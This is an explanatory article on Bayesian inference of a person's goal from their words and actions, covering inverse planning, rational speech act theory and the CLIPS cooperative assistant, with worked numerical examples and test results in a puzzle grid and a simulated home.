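# Bayesian goal inference from what people say and what they do

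## How speech and behavior each give evidence about a goal

Bayesian goal inference is a method for working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they say and do. The observer lists the goals the person might have, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Cognitive scientists use the method to model how people understand one another, and roboticists use it to build assistants that can help without complete instructions. A goal here is an end state that the person knows and the observer does not, such as having a certain object in hand or a table set for four.

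Speech alone or behavior alone is not always enough to identify a person's goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), which introduces an assistant called CLIPS, gives the example of a person who asks, "Can you hold that door?" The words could refer to the door the speaker has just walked past or the one ahead. Seeing which way the speaker is walking lets a listener easily tell which door is meant. But someone who sees the speaker walking and hears nothing may not realize that the speaker wants help.

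### Bayes' rule for goals

Write g for a possible goal and E for whatever the observer has seen or heard. Bayes' rule then reads:

P(g | E) ∝ P(E | g) × P(g)

The last term, P(g), is the prior, the probability of the goal before any evidence. P(E | g) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if g were the true goal. Multiplying the two for every goal on the list, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior, P(g | E). The sign ∝ ("proportional to") shows that the formula leaves out the rescaling.

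Bayes' rule is useful because predicting how a person with a given goal would act is much easier than working out the goal directly from the action. For example, it is easier to say how a person who wanted to leave by the north door, or by any other door, would probably walk than to say what a person walking north must want. The observer needs a list of possible goals to begin with, and a goal missing from that list can never gain any probability. The observer also needs a theory of how goals produce evidence, which means a theory of how people plan their movements and a theory of how they choose their words. Two separate lines of research in cognitive science supplied these theories.

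### Inverse planning: actions as evidence

Inverse planning infers a goal from actions by working out which goal would have made them a sensible plan. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out actions that lead to it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare inverse planning to vision, which researchers often describe as computer graphics run backwards because it infers a scene from the image it produced.

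Baker and colleagues model the agent's situation as a Markov decision problem, a standard formalism that specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and each action's effects and penalty. In their simple mazes, standing still or stepping up, down, left or right carries a penalty of 1, and a diagonal step carries a penalty of the square root of 2. The penalties stop when the agent reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational agent takes the shortest path.

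Real agents wander a little, and a model that expected perfection would have to reject the true goal at the first wasted step. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann formula, also known as the softmax rule, which makes better actions more probable without making worse ones impossible:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′))

Here, s is the current state and a is the action taken. Q(s, a) is the expected cost of reaching goal g when the agent starts with that action, and the sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ that the agent could have taken. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how strongly the agent favors actions with lower expected cost.

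Suppose a person stands between two doors and would reach the left door two steps sooner by first going left than by first going right. If β is 0, the extra steps don't affect the choice, and someone who wants the left door goes left only half the time. The probability of going left rises to 0.73 at a β of 0.5 and to 0.98 at a β of 2. If the layout is symmetrical and both doors start out equally likely, these three numbers are also the observer's posterior for the left door after seeing one step to the left. An observer who assumes a low β therefore learns little from any single movement, while one who assumes a high β infers the goal quickly but can be badly misled by a detour.

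Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people from MIT's subject pool. The 99 clips showed a small circle moving across a 17-by-9 grid that contained three goals marked with letters and a wall rising from the bottom edge. Each clip stopped before the circle reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some clips the wall was solid, so the circle had to go around the top to reach either the upper right or the lower right corner, and participants rated those two goals about equally while it did so. In others the wall had a gap. When the circle went around the top anyway, participants rated the lower goal as less likely, because an agent that wanted it would have taken the shortcut. The circle moved the same way in both cases, but the gap gave it an alternative route, which enters the Boltzmann formula through the denominator.

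How well the model matched people depended on what it counted as a goal. A version in which the agent pursued one fixed goal throughout had a correlation of 0.82 with participants' ratings. Allowing one intermediate stop raised this to 0.93, and allowing the agent to change its mind on the way raised it to 0.97. These correlations are limited evidence for inverse planning, because a crude rule of thumb that considered only the latest step reached 0.96. Most clips were too easy to distinguish the two accounts. Better evidence comes from clips in which the latest steps fitted the upper and lower goals equally well and only the earlier route favored one of them. In a typical case, participants rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one. The planning models reproduced that preference, but the rule of thumb did not.

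In a further experiment, 23 participants predicted where an agent would go next after it had repeatedly passed through the same out-of-the-way square. The version of the model with intermediate stops correlated at 0.96 with their answers, while the version with a single fixed goal correlated at −0.03. The list of goals matters at least as much as the mathematics applied to it, and it also affects β. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal version fitted best with a β of 0.5 and the version with changeable goals with a β of 2, because a model that cannot represent a change of mind has to count it as noise. A low fitted β may therefore mean that the agent is careless or that the modeler left out what the agent was actually doing.

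Baker and colleagues also made inference easier by telling participants that the circles were intelligent aliens moving toward goals, and by assuming in their models that the agent could see the whole maze. But a person who does not know that a door is locked will rationally walk toward it. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) accounts for this by keeping the Boltzmann formula but computing the costs from the state the agent believes it is in, then inferring the goal and the beliefs together.

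### Rational speech acts: utterances as evidence

The philosopher Paul Grice hoped to treat talking as "a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior". Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review a theory that puts this ambition into equations. Rational speech act theory supposes that speakers choose their words in order to be understood, and that listeners interpret the words on that assumption. The listener applies Bayes' rule to an utterance u and an unknown state of affairs w:

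P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w)

For the likelihood, the theory uses a speaker who is more likely to pick an utterance the more useful it is:

P(u | w) ∝ exp(α U(u, w)), with U(u, w) = log P₀(w | u)

The number α plays the same role for words as β does for movements. The usefulness U measures how confident an imagined, very simple listener would become of the true state w after hearing u. This listener, whose beliefs are P₀, takes every sentence literally, discarding the states in which the sentence is false and keeping the others in their prior proportions. Without a simple listener of this kind, the speaker would have to reason about a listener who reasons about the speaker, and so on forever.

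Goodman and Frank illustrate the theory with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker says, "My friend has glasses," when the only alternative was "My friend has a hat." Literally, the sentence fits two faces equally well, yet most people pick the face with glasses and no hat. The theory predicts this choice because a simple listener who hears "hat" is certain which face is meant, whereas one who hears "glasses" gives two faces probability one half each. With α at 1, a speaker whose friend wears both will therefore say "hat" two times in three and "glasses" one time in three. A speaker whose friend has only glasses must say "glasses". If the faces were equally likely to begin with, the listener who hears "glasses" gives the face without a hat probability 0.75 and the face with one 0.25. Raising α to 4 increases the probability of the face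 without a hat to about 0.94. As in the example of the gap in the wall, the inference depends on something that did not happen, here the speaker saying "hat".

The theory has done well in experiments of this sort. In one, people spread 100 dollars in bets over the objects a speaker might have meant, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets. Some extensions of the theory penalize utterances that are long or difficult to produce. Others let the listener infer something about the speaker along with the state of the world, which is close to inferring the speaker's goal. For example, if someone complains that a kettle cost a thousand dollars, the modeled listener infers that the kettle was probably not that expensive and that the speaker is unhappy about the price.

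Speakers may not be as rational as the theory assumes. Goodman and Frank note that people talk under time pressure, make mistakes, and often say more than they need to, as in "glasses and no hat". They present the theory mainly as an account of what listeners assume about speakers, and that assumption can be useful even if it somewhat overstates how rational speakers are. A more practical difficulty is determining which other utterances the speaker could have chosen. In the faces example, the experimenter announces that only two sentences are possible. Ordinary conversation allows indefinitely many, and Goodman and Frank list how people arrive at the relevant ones as an open question. Even when a modeler supplies a set, the calculation can take too long as the number of utterances or states grows.

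### One formula for both

The Boltzmann formula and the speaker equation have the same form. In both, someone chooses from a set of options, and an exponential function turns each option's value into a probability. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that this form covers many, though not all, of the ways people can show a robot what they want. Their method infers a reward function r, which scores a whole course of behavior, or trajectory. An end-state goal is a simple case of this, with a high score for reaching the end state and a deduction for each step.

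Their recipe needs a set C of options the person could have chosen, and a "grounding function" ψ that translates each option into robot behavior, so that the reward function has something to score. The probability of choosing option c is then:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. When a person demonstrates a task by doing it, the options are all the trajectories the person could have followed, and the grounding leaves them as they are. This is inverse planning, scored over whole trajectories instead of single steps. When a person gives an instruction, the options are all the instructions the person might have given, and each one stands for an even mixture of the trajectories that comply with it. (The score of a mixture is the average score of its members.) Even switching a robot off fits the scheme. The person could have let it carry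 on and preferred that it stop where it was, which is bad news about whatever it was going to do next.

The treatment of language explains why a robot should not obey an instruction in just any way that technically satisfies it. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with not moving at all, but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. The robot can infer this by comparing the instruction with its alternatives. Jeon and colleagues describe their version of language feedback as equivalent to the rational speech act model. Both models compare what the speaker said with what else they could have said, but the payoffs differ slightly. Goodman and Frank's speaker wants the listener to believe the right thing, whereas the speaker in Jeon and colleagues' model wants the robot to do the right thing. The second payoff is arguably more natural for an assistant, and the two will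 often favor the same words.

Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for using the exponential. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann formula gives the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that assumes nothing further about the person. Each amount of shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of β. No shortfall corresponds to an infinite β, the shortfall of someone choosing at random to a β of 0, and any larger shortfall to a negative β, which describes a person who leans toward the worst options. This argument justifies the formula as a modest default but does not guarantee that human errors follow it.

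The robot also has to guess which options the person had in mind, because the formula does not specify them. If its guess about this set, C, is wrong, its inference about the reward may be wrong too. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for every kind of feedback where the person does not choose from an explicit menu, which includes speech and ordinary movement.

### Combining words and actions

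Once both kinds of evidence have likelihoods, we can combine them by multiplying. Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018), in *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, came close to this with a game in which two players had to find an object by exchanging messages of at most two words. One player saw only the object's letter and the other only its digit. Either player could end the game at any time by clicking on an object, so if a partner sent another message instead of clicking, the player could infer that the partner had not yet found the object. But nearly all of the behavior in that game was talk.

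Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) combined goal inference from speech with goal inference from actions in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. In their example, a person and a robot work together in a maze with colored keys, locked doors and four gems, and the person wants one of the gems. The model assumes that the person forms a joint plan for both of them, in which the robot fetches the blue key and hands it over, and the person unlocks the blue door and picks up the gem behind it. The person's movements follow the plan, with Boltzmann noise. The person's request, "Can you pass me the blue key?", describes the robot's part of the plan. The goal therefore determines the plan, which produces both the words and the actions.

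For an utterance u and a series of actions a₁ to aₜ, taken in states s₁ to sₜ, this gives the joint posterior:

P(g | u, a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π) × P(a₁ | s₁, π) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

where π is the joint plan that goes with goal g. In words, the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior, times the likelihood of the utterance, times the likelihoods of all the actions. Ying and colleagues obtain the utterance likelihood from a language model, and they include the robot's actions in the product along with the person's, since their observer is a third party watching the whole team.

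Ying and colleagues remark that this model is odd because it treats the team as a single mind with a shared plan, yet has one member tell the other what the plan is. They defend it as an approximation that means the observer doesn't have to track each member's beliefs about the other's beliefs.

The multiplication also assumes that words and actions are independent once the plan is known. Someone who asks for the blue key is more likely than others to be walking toward the blue door, and the plan must account for all of that connection. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply several kinds of feedback, each with its own β. They point out that this leaves some information unused, because a person who could have either spoken or acted reveals something by choosing to speak. The assumption fails when one mistake affects both speech and movement, such as misremembering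 which key opens the door, and the product then counts one error as two pieces of evidence.

A small example shows what the multiplication accomplishes. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a cook who says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil, from which a robot gathers that pasta is likelier than rice. Add a third dish and some invented numbers. Goal A is an Italian rice dish, B is pasta and C is a bowl of Japanese noodles, and all three are equally likely at the start. The remark has a likelihood of 0.6 under A, 0.6 under B and 0.1 under C. The likelihoods of the cook's actions so far are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. (Likelihoods need not add up to 1 across goals, because each answers a separate "what if".)

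| Goal | Utterance likelihood | Action likelihood | Posterior from words alone | Posterior from actions alone | Posterior from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Italian rice dish | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| B: pasta | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| C: Japanese noodles | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

A and B are tied at 0.46 based on the words alone, and B and C are tied at 0.44 based on the actions alone. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives 0.12 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.08 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.68, gives B a probability of 0.71. The robot can therefore reach for the pasta with some confidence, which neither the remark nor the boiling water alone would have justified.

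The remark and the actions distinguish different pairs of goals. The remark is equally probable under A and B, but the actions are four times as probable under B as under A. To distinguish B from C, we need the remark, which is six times as probable under B, because the actions are equally probable under both.

A drawback of this arithmetic is that many weakly informative actions can outweigh a remark, because the remark enters the product only once while each action adds another factor. If the cook now took five further steps, each only one and a half times as probable under C as under B, together they would favor C by about 7.6 to one, enough to overturn the six-to-one advantage that the word "Italian" had given to pasta.

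## How the CLIPS assistant infers a goal and decides how to help

In Ying and colleagues' model, an outside observer infers which goal a person and a robot are pursuing. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS, adapts this model for an assistant that works with the person and has to act while still unsure of the goal. For each goal the person might have, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model how the person would plan, move and speak. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to infer how likely each goal is, given what the person has done and said, and then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over those goals.

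### The assistance game

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the problem as an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share the same costs, but only the human knows the goal. The human may speak at any step, and the game ends when the pair reach the goal or run out of time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined an earlier game of this kind, in which the robot's payoff is the human's reward. Sharing the payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the rules require neither.

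Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. A robot watches and then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51, while the robot knows only that the two values add up to 1 and considers every split equally likely. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects people to work as though they were alone learns from this only that staples are worth more. Its average estimate of a staple's value rises to 0.75, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.02 on the items they made themselves and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

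A robot that expects people to teach should interpret their choices differently, and people should take that into account in turn. These adjustments can lead to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't look for an equilibrium because computing one is intractable in general, and they suspect it requires more strategic reasoning than people actually do.

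Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the search for the best pair of strategies easier by reducing it to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here, the hidden part is the human's goal. The reduced problem is still hard, partly because each "action" in it is a rule specifying what the human does under every possible goal. CLIPS avoids this by fixing a model of the human in advance, so the human becomes part of the assistant's environment and only the assistant has decisions to make. The resulting problem is also a POMDP, but approximate methods can handle it.

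*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates a drawback of this shortcut with building blocks. A robot has to tell which of two shapes a person is building. The first shape allows only one next move, while the second allows that move or another equally good one. If the robot models the person as working alone, seeing the shared move can at most double the odds of the first shape. A robot that initially gave the first shape a probability below one third will therefore still favor the second. If the person wants the first shape, nothing they do with the blocks will stop the robot from building the wrong one. A robot that expects the person to choose informative moves avoids this problem because it takes the shared move as a signal for the first shape.

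Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to reach an optimal equilibrium in a special class of games, those in which every goal has its own signal and signaling carries no penalty for the person. The person modeled in CLIPS does not choose movements to signal a goal, so similar limits can arise there, but people using CLIPS can also correct the robot by speaking.

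### Planning for both parties

CLIPS adopts the joint plan from Ying and colleagues' model, so it avoids reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base the joint plan on what psychologists call joint intentionality, people's tendency when working together to think about what "we" are doing and to expect the others to do their share.

The plan uses the Boltzmann formula, applied to pairs of actions:

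P(aʰ, aʳ | s, π) ∝ exp(−β Q(s, aʰ, aʳ))

Here aʰ is the human's action, aʳ is the assistant's action, and Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the pair start from state s with those two actions. To keep the planning manageable, the two take turns, so one of the actions is always to do nothing. The joint plan π gives action probabilities in any state, including states off the best route, so the assistant can still interpret the human's movements after the assistant does something the human did not plan for.

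CLIPS searches ahead from the current state, because estimating Q for every possible state would take too long. It reuses the results to guide its search at the next step.

People also differ in how they like to divide work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues test the assistant in a puzzle grid where the goal is one of four gems, and the assistant considers four possible sets of action costs alongside the gems. Picking up a key costs the human 5 and the robot 1 in all four sets. In two of them, the human's other actions cost twice as much as usual, which describes someone who would rather have the robot move around. Unlocking a door costs the robot 5 instead of 1 in two of the sets. Without these alternatives, if the human asked for a key they could easily have reached, the assistant might take the request as evidence for the wrong gem.

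The assistant also estimates how careful the human is, represented by the parameter β. It starts with a probability distribution over 33 values of β from 1/8 to 32 and updates it as the human acts. A few wasted steps can therefore lower the estimate of β as well as change the probabilities of the goals.

Real people may not plan like this. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, they cite CLIPS among systems whose planning-based models of humans can differ significantly from real behavior, and they warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with real users. The assumption of a joint plan is most doubtful when the human has not thought about the assistant's part at all, because the model then attributes the human's movements to a division of labor that never existed.

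### From a plan to an utterance

To judge how well an utterance fits a plan, CLIPS models how the plan would have led someone to say it. At each step, the modeled human speaks with a fixed probability. If they speak, CLIPS runs the joint plan forward for a set number of steps to list the upcoming actions, then removes those that people would be unlikely to mention. In the puzzle grid, it removes all the walking and keeps picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors.

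From the remaining actions, the model randomly picks a small subset, with at most three actions in the puzzle grid and four in the simulated home, the second test environment. CLIPS turns the subset into a formal command, replacing the names of particular objects with descriptions, so "robot hands over Key 2" becomes "robot hands over a key that is red". This replacement introduces ambiguity because two plans that use different red keys can produce the same command.

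A language model then connects the command to ordinary English. Its prompt contains examples of commands paired with utterances, 18 for the puzzle grid and 12 for the simulated home. One example pairs a command for the robot to hand over a blue key with "Hand me the blue key." The model only scores the utterance the assistant has heard, rather than generating text. It gives a probability to each successive piece of the sentence, and multiplying these probabilities gives P(u | c), the probability of utterance u given command c.

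In *Research Statement*, Tan (2024), CLIPS's first author, explains this division of labor. Language models handle varied phrasings well, but Tan considers them unreliable at planning and at reasoning about other minds, so CLIPS leaves those tasks to the planner and Bayes' rule.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deliberately used base models, which have had no further training on instructions or human preferences. Such training can make a model overconfident, putting nearly all its probability on a few phrasings and almost none on other natural ones. Language-model probabilities, including those of base models, are often sensitive to irrelevant features such as typos and length, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) note in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Much of this effect should cancel out in CLIPS, because it scores the same utterance under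 every command and uses only the ratios of those scores.

The assistant never sees the formal command. It has to consider every command that the plan could have produced and add up the results:

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π)

The sum runs over the possible commands c, and P(c | π) is the probability that the plan produces each one.

Suppose a person says, "Can you pass me the red key?" and the assistant is considering two plans. In plan A, the robot hands over a red key and later unlocks a blue door. The person could mention either action or both, which gives three possible commands, all equally likely. In plan B, the robot only unlocks a green door, so there is only one possible command. The language-model likelihoods in this example are invented.

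| Plan | Formal command | P(c \| π) | P(u \| c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Robot hands over a red key | 1/3 | 0.03 |
| A | Robot hands over a red key and unlocks a blue door | 1/3 | 0.004 |
| A | Robot unlocks a blue door | 1/3 | 0.0001 |
| B | Robot unlocks a green door | 1 | 0.0001 |

The utterance has a probability of (0.03 + 0.004 + 0.0001) / 3, or about 0.0114, under plan A and 0.0001 under plan B, so it favors A by about 114 to 1. Even the best-fitting command gives the utterance a probability of only 0.03, because there are many ways to ask for a key, but this does not matter as long as the utterance is much less probable under the other plan.

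The request leaves out half of what plan A needs from the robot. The sum accounts for this because it includes the possibility that a person with plan A might ask only for the key. The assistant can then unlock the blue door without being asked. But when a plan has more actions the person could mention, its probability is divided among more possible requests. If handing over the key were the only action worth mentioning in plan A, the ratio would be 300 to 1.

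The speaker in CLIPS is simpler than the one in rational speech act theory, who chooses words by imagining how a listener would interpret them. The CLIPS speaker picks a random subset of the plan and does not check whether the description is clear. A simulated speaker who wants Key 2 is just as likely to ask for "a red key" when three red keys are in view as when there is one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure misses some of the reasons people prefer one utterance to another. They argue that it captures the main ones, because the utterances are short, concern the plan and mention its important parts.

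### Updating the probabilities

The assistant keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a set of action costs, along with the joint plan that follows from them. Every hypothesis has a weight w, which is its current probability. When the human speaks and acts, the weight changes as follows:

new w ∝ w × P(u | π) × P(aʰ | s, π)

If the human says nothing, the utterance factor drops out. The full algorithm also multiplies by the probability that the human would speak at that moment, but this probability is fixed at the same value for every goal, so it cancels. Silence therefore doesn't affect CLIPS's inference about the goal, whereas a human observer might reason that someone who needed a key from the robot would have asked for it by now.

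In the example, if both plans start out equally likely, the request raises the probability of plan A to about 0.99. Now suppose the person's next few steps are ten times as probable under plan B. The odds for A fall from 114 to 1 to about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 0.92. If plan B had also involved a red key, but a different one, the utterance could have been equally likely under both plans. Only the person's steps would then have changed the probabilities, raising B to 0.91.

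If there are few enough hypotheses, the assistant can list them all and do exact Bayesian inference under the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this in their experiments, which is one reason their environments are small.

### Why the assistant ignores its own past actions

Ying and colleagues' outside observer counts the robot's actions as evidence along with the person's. The assistant could do the same, since the joint plan assigns probabilities to its actions too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperation did this, and that it can badly mislead the assistant.

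Suppose the assistant has not moved yet because it is waiting for more information, and two goals are equally likely. Under the first, the person needs help, and the joint plan has the assistant set off at once with probability 0.9 and stay put with probability 0.1. Under the second, the person can manage alone, and the assistant stays put with probability 0.9. If the assistant counted its own idleness as evidence, each idle turn would favor the second goal by 9 to 1. After three turns, the odds would be 729 to 1 that the person needs no help. The assistant would then have strong reason to stay idle, and each further idle turn would make it more certain.

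The assistant chooses its own actions without knowing the human's goal, so those actions cannot reveal what the goal is. Treating them as if they came from the human's plan is a mistake. CLIPS corrects for this with the do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Writing do(aʳ) instead of aʳ marks the action as an intervention and removes the link between it and its supposed causes. In the formula, the factor P(aʰ, aʳ | s, π), which covers both parties' actions, becomes P(aʰ | s, π), which covers only the human's.

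The assistant still accounts for the effects of its own actions. If it has unlocked a door, it treats the door as open when it interprets the human's next steps. If the human then walks through the door, that counts as evidence about their goal in the usual way.

### Choosing how to help

The assistant now has a probability for each goal and has to pick an action. CLIPS calculates what each available action would cost under every hypothesis and averages the results:

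expected cost of aʳ = Σ w × Q(s, aʰ, aʳ)

The sum runs over the hypotheses, each with its own weight w and Q. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Q includes the remaining effort of both the human and the robot, so the assistant favors actions that reduce the team's total work.

This rule can favor an action that is not best for the most likely goal. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, which is the more likely goal, but using the key there puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the blue gem has a probability of 0.6 and the green gem 0.4. Unlocking Door 2 leads to a total cost of 10 if the person wants the blue gem and 40 if the person wants the green one, while unlocking Door 3 leads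 to a total cost of 11 either way. The expected cost is 22 for Door 2 and 11 for Door 3, so the robot unlocks Door 3.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this rule with an assistant that draws one goal at random from the posterior and follows the plan for that goal. In the puzzle with the red doors, the random assistant unlocked Door 2 only about 66% of the time, because it planned for one gem at a time. Its plans were also longer on average. It did better than CLIPS in the one puzzle where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, because it sometimes drew the right one, while CLIPS confidently took the wrong actions.

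To save time, the assistant ignores any hypothesis with a weight below 0.02 when it chooses an action, which weakens the protection that averaging provides. A goal with a probability of 0.01 then has no influence on the choice, even if the action would ruin that goal and do enormous harm.

### Why the assistant never values a question

The averaging rule is called the QMDP approximation, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995. It is named after the Q-values of the ordinary Markov decision problem, the version in which nothing is hidden. A full solution to the POMDP would account for what the assistant might learn later. QMDP avoids that calculation by assuming, in the words of *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), that "full observability will be obtained at the next time step". In an assistance game, the assistant therefore plans as though it will learn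 the goal right after its next action, whatever that action is.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two gems, which lie behind different doors. The total cost is 10 if the robot unlocks the right door and 20 if it unlocks the wrong one. The robot could also wait for a turn, which costs 1, or ask which gem the person wants, which costs 2.

| Robot's next action | Expected cost according to QMDP | True expected cost |
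|---|---|---|
| Unlock one of the doors | 15 | 15 |
| Ask, then unlock the right door | 12 | 12 |
| Wait for a turn | 11 | 11 if the person's next move reveals the goal, 16 if it reveals nothing |

QMDP calculates the cost of asking correctly, but for the wrong reason. It adds the cost of the question to the cost of proceeding with full knowledge of the goal, and it would make the same calculation for any other action that leaves the doors as they are. Waiting therefore seems to provide the same knowledge at a lower cost. Under QMDP, a question can never be worth more than waiting at the same cost, so the robot in this example waits even if the person is standing still and will reveal nothing. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) makes the general point that QMDP leaves out how future observations could improve later decisions.

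The approximation can be reasonable when the assistant receives information without having to seek it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* defends it for robots that people steer continuously, since every movement of the controls gives evidence about the goal. It adds that QMDP is fast enough to react to users, and that constant questions would probably frustrate them. A follow-up, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), keeps the method but acknowledges that it performs poorly when the robot needs to seek information. CLIPS falls in between, because a person walking through a maze usually keeps giving evidence, but someone who makes a request and then waits for the robot does not.

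The published version of CLIPS could not ask a question even if its decision rule favored one, because only the human can speak. NUS Computing's feature *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025) describes the system as able to ask for clarification, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this as future work. They propose belief-space planning, in which the assistant would plan over its own possible future beliefs as well as the possible states of the world, and so could foresee that one action would leave it better informed than another. They suggest that the assistant could later produce its own language and plan its questions in the same way. Belief-space planning is computationally difficult because there are far more possible beliefs than possible goals. In the research plan *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Tan (2025) proposes to make this planning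 fast enough for real-time use by approximating beliefs in a compact form.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, with Tan as a co-author, have since built an assistant called REVOIR that does weigh questions against actions. It uses a language model to propose several things the user might want. It then simulates how users with those different wishes would answer a question, and works out how well it could act after each answer. REVOIR asks only if the expected result, minus the cost of the question, is better than the result of acting at once. In the example with two gems behind different doors, asking has a cost of 12 and unlocking a door has a cost of 15, so the robot should ask. In the puzzle with the red doors, knowing the goal would save only 0.6 on average, because Door 3 is nearly as good as Door 2 for the blue gem. A question that costs 2 would therefore not be worth asking, even though the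 assistant is quite unsure which gem the person wants.

On a benchmark of cooking tasks in which simulated users had hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included example users. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. But REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only because it leads to another. In the cooking tasks, it also had to ask all its questions before it began to act. Its users leave all the physical work to the assistant, so it can't learn from their movements, which are one of the two kinds of evidence that CLIPS uses.

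## How CLIPS did on ambiguous requests in a puzzle grid and a simulated home

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 55 problems, 30 in a puzzle grid and 25 in a simulated home. In a typical problem, a person takes a few steps toward a goal and then gives an ambiguous instruction. The assistant must infer the goal and help. CLIPS inferred the goal better and helped more efficiently than assistants that used only the words, only the actions or the literal meaning of the request. But several features of the test favored CLIPS.

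### The two test environments

The puzzle grid, called Doors, Keys & Gems, is a maze where the person wants one of four gems. A key opens only doors of its own color and disappears after one use. The robot can pick up keys, unlock doors and hand over a key when it is next to the person, but it cannot pick up gems. Both players can see the whole maze.

The problems vary in three ways. The instruction may be ambiguous (a request for "the red key" when there are several) or partial (a request for only some of what the person needs). It may mention only what the robot should do, or also what the person is about to do. The person's words and actions together may identify the gem, or may leave several gems plausible. The person speaks only once, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues judged that further instructions would make the goal too easy to infer.

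The simulated home comes from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. CLIPS worked from a symbolic description of the home, which lists the objects, their locations and the possible actions, so it did not have to recognize anything in an image. The 25 problems fall into three scenarios:

| Scenario | Possible goals | What the person might want |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing food | 6 | The ingredients for one of three salads or three stews |
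| Setting the table | 12 | One to four places, with plates alone, with plates and cutlery, or with plates, cutlery and bowls |
| Serving drinks | 12 | Wine or juice with one to three glasses, either alone or with food and forks |

Some instructions in the home don't specify the number of items, as in "Can you help with these plates?" Others don't specify the type, as in a request for two glasses when there are both wineglasses and water glasses. In 10 of the problems, the person gives one instruction, does a little more and then gives another.

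### How context settles a request

In one of the grid puzzles, the person asks for a red key when there are three. CLIPS infers that the person wants the yellow gem and needs Key 2 to reach it, so the robot fetches that key. An assistant that considered only the literal meaning of the request would have no reason to prefer Key 2 to the other red keys.

In another puzzle, the person asks for help with "this" door while standing equally close to two doors, so distance, the usual clue to what "this" means, can't identify the door. Getting the red gem is the only goal that fits what the person has done and said. Reaching that gem requires Door 3, so CLIPS chooses Door 3.

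Context can also show that a request is incomplete. One person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS has the robot pick up both, while the literal assistants bring only one. CLIPS does this because its model of speech allows for people mentioning only part of their plan.

A different person asks the robot to unlock a blue door and says they are going to get a red key. The robot therefore has information about both its own part of the joint plan and the person's. CLIPS infers that the robot should unlock Door 4 so that the person can then unlock Door 5.

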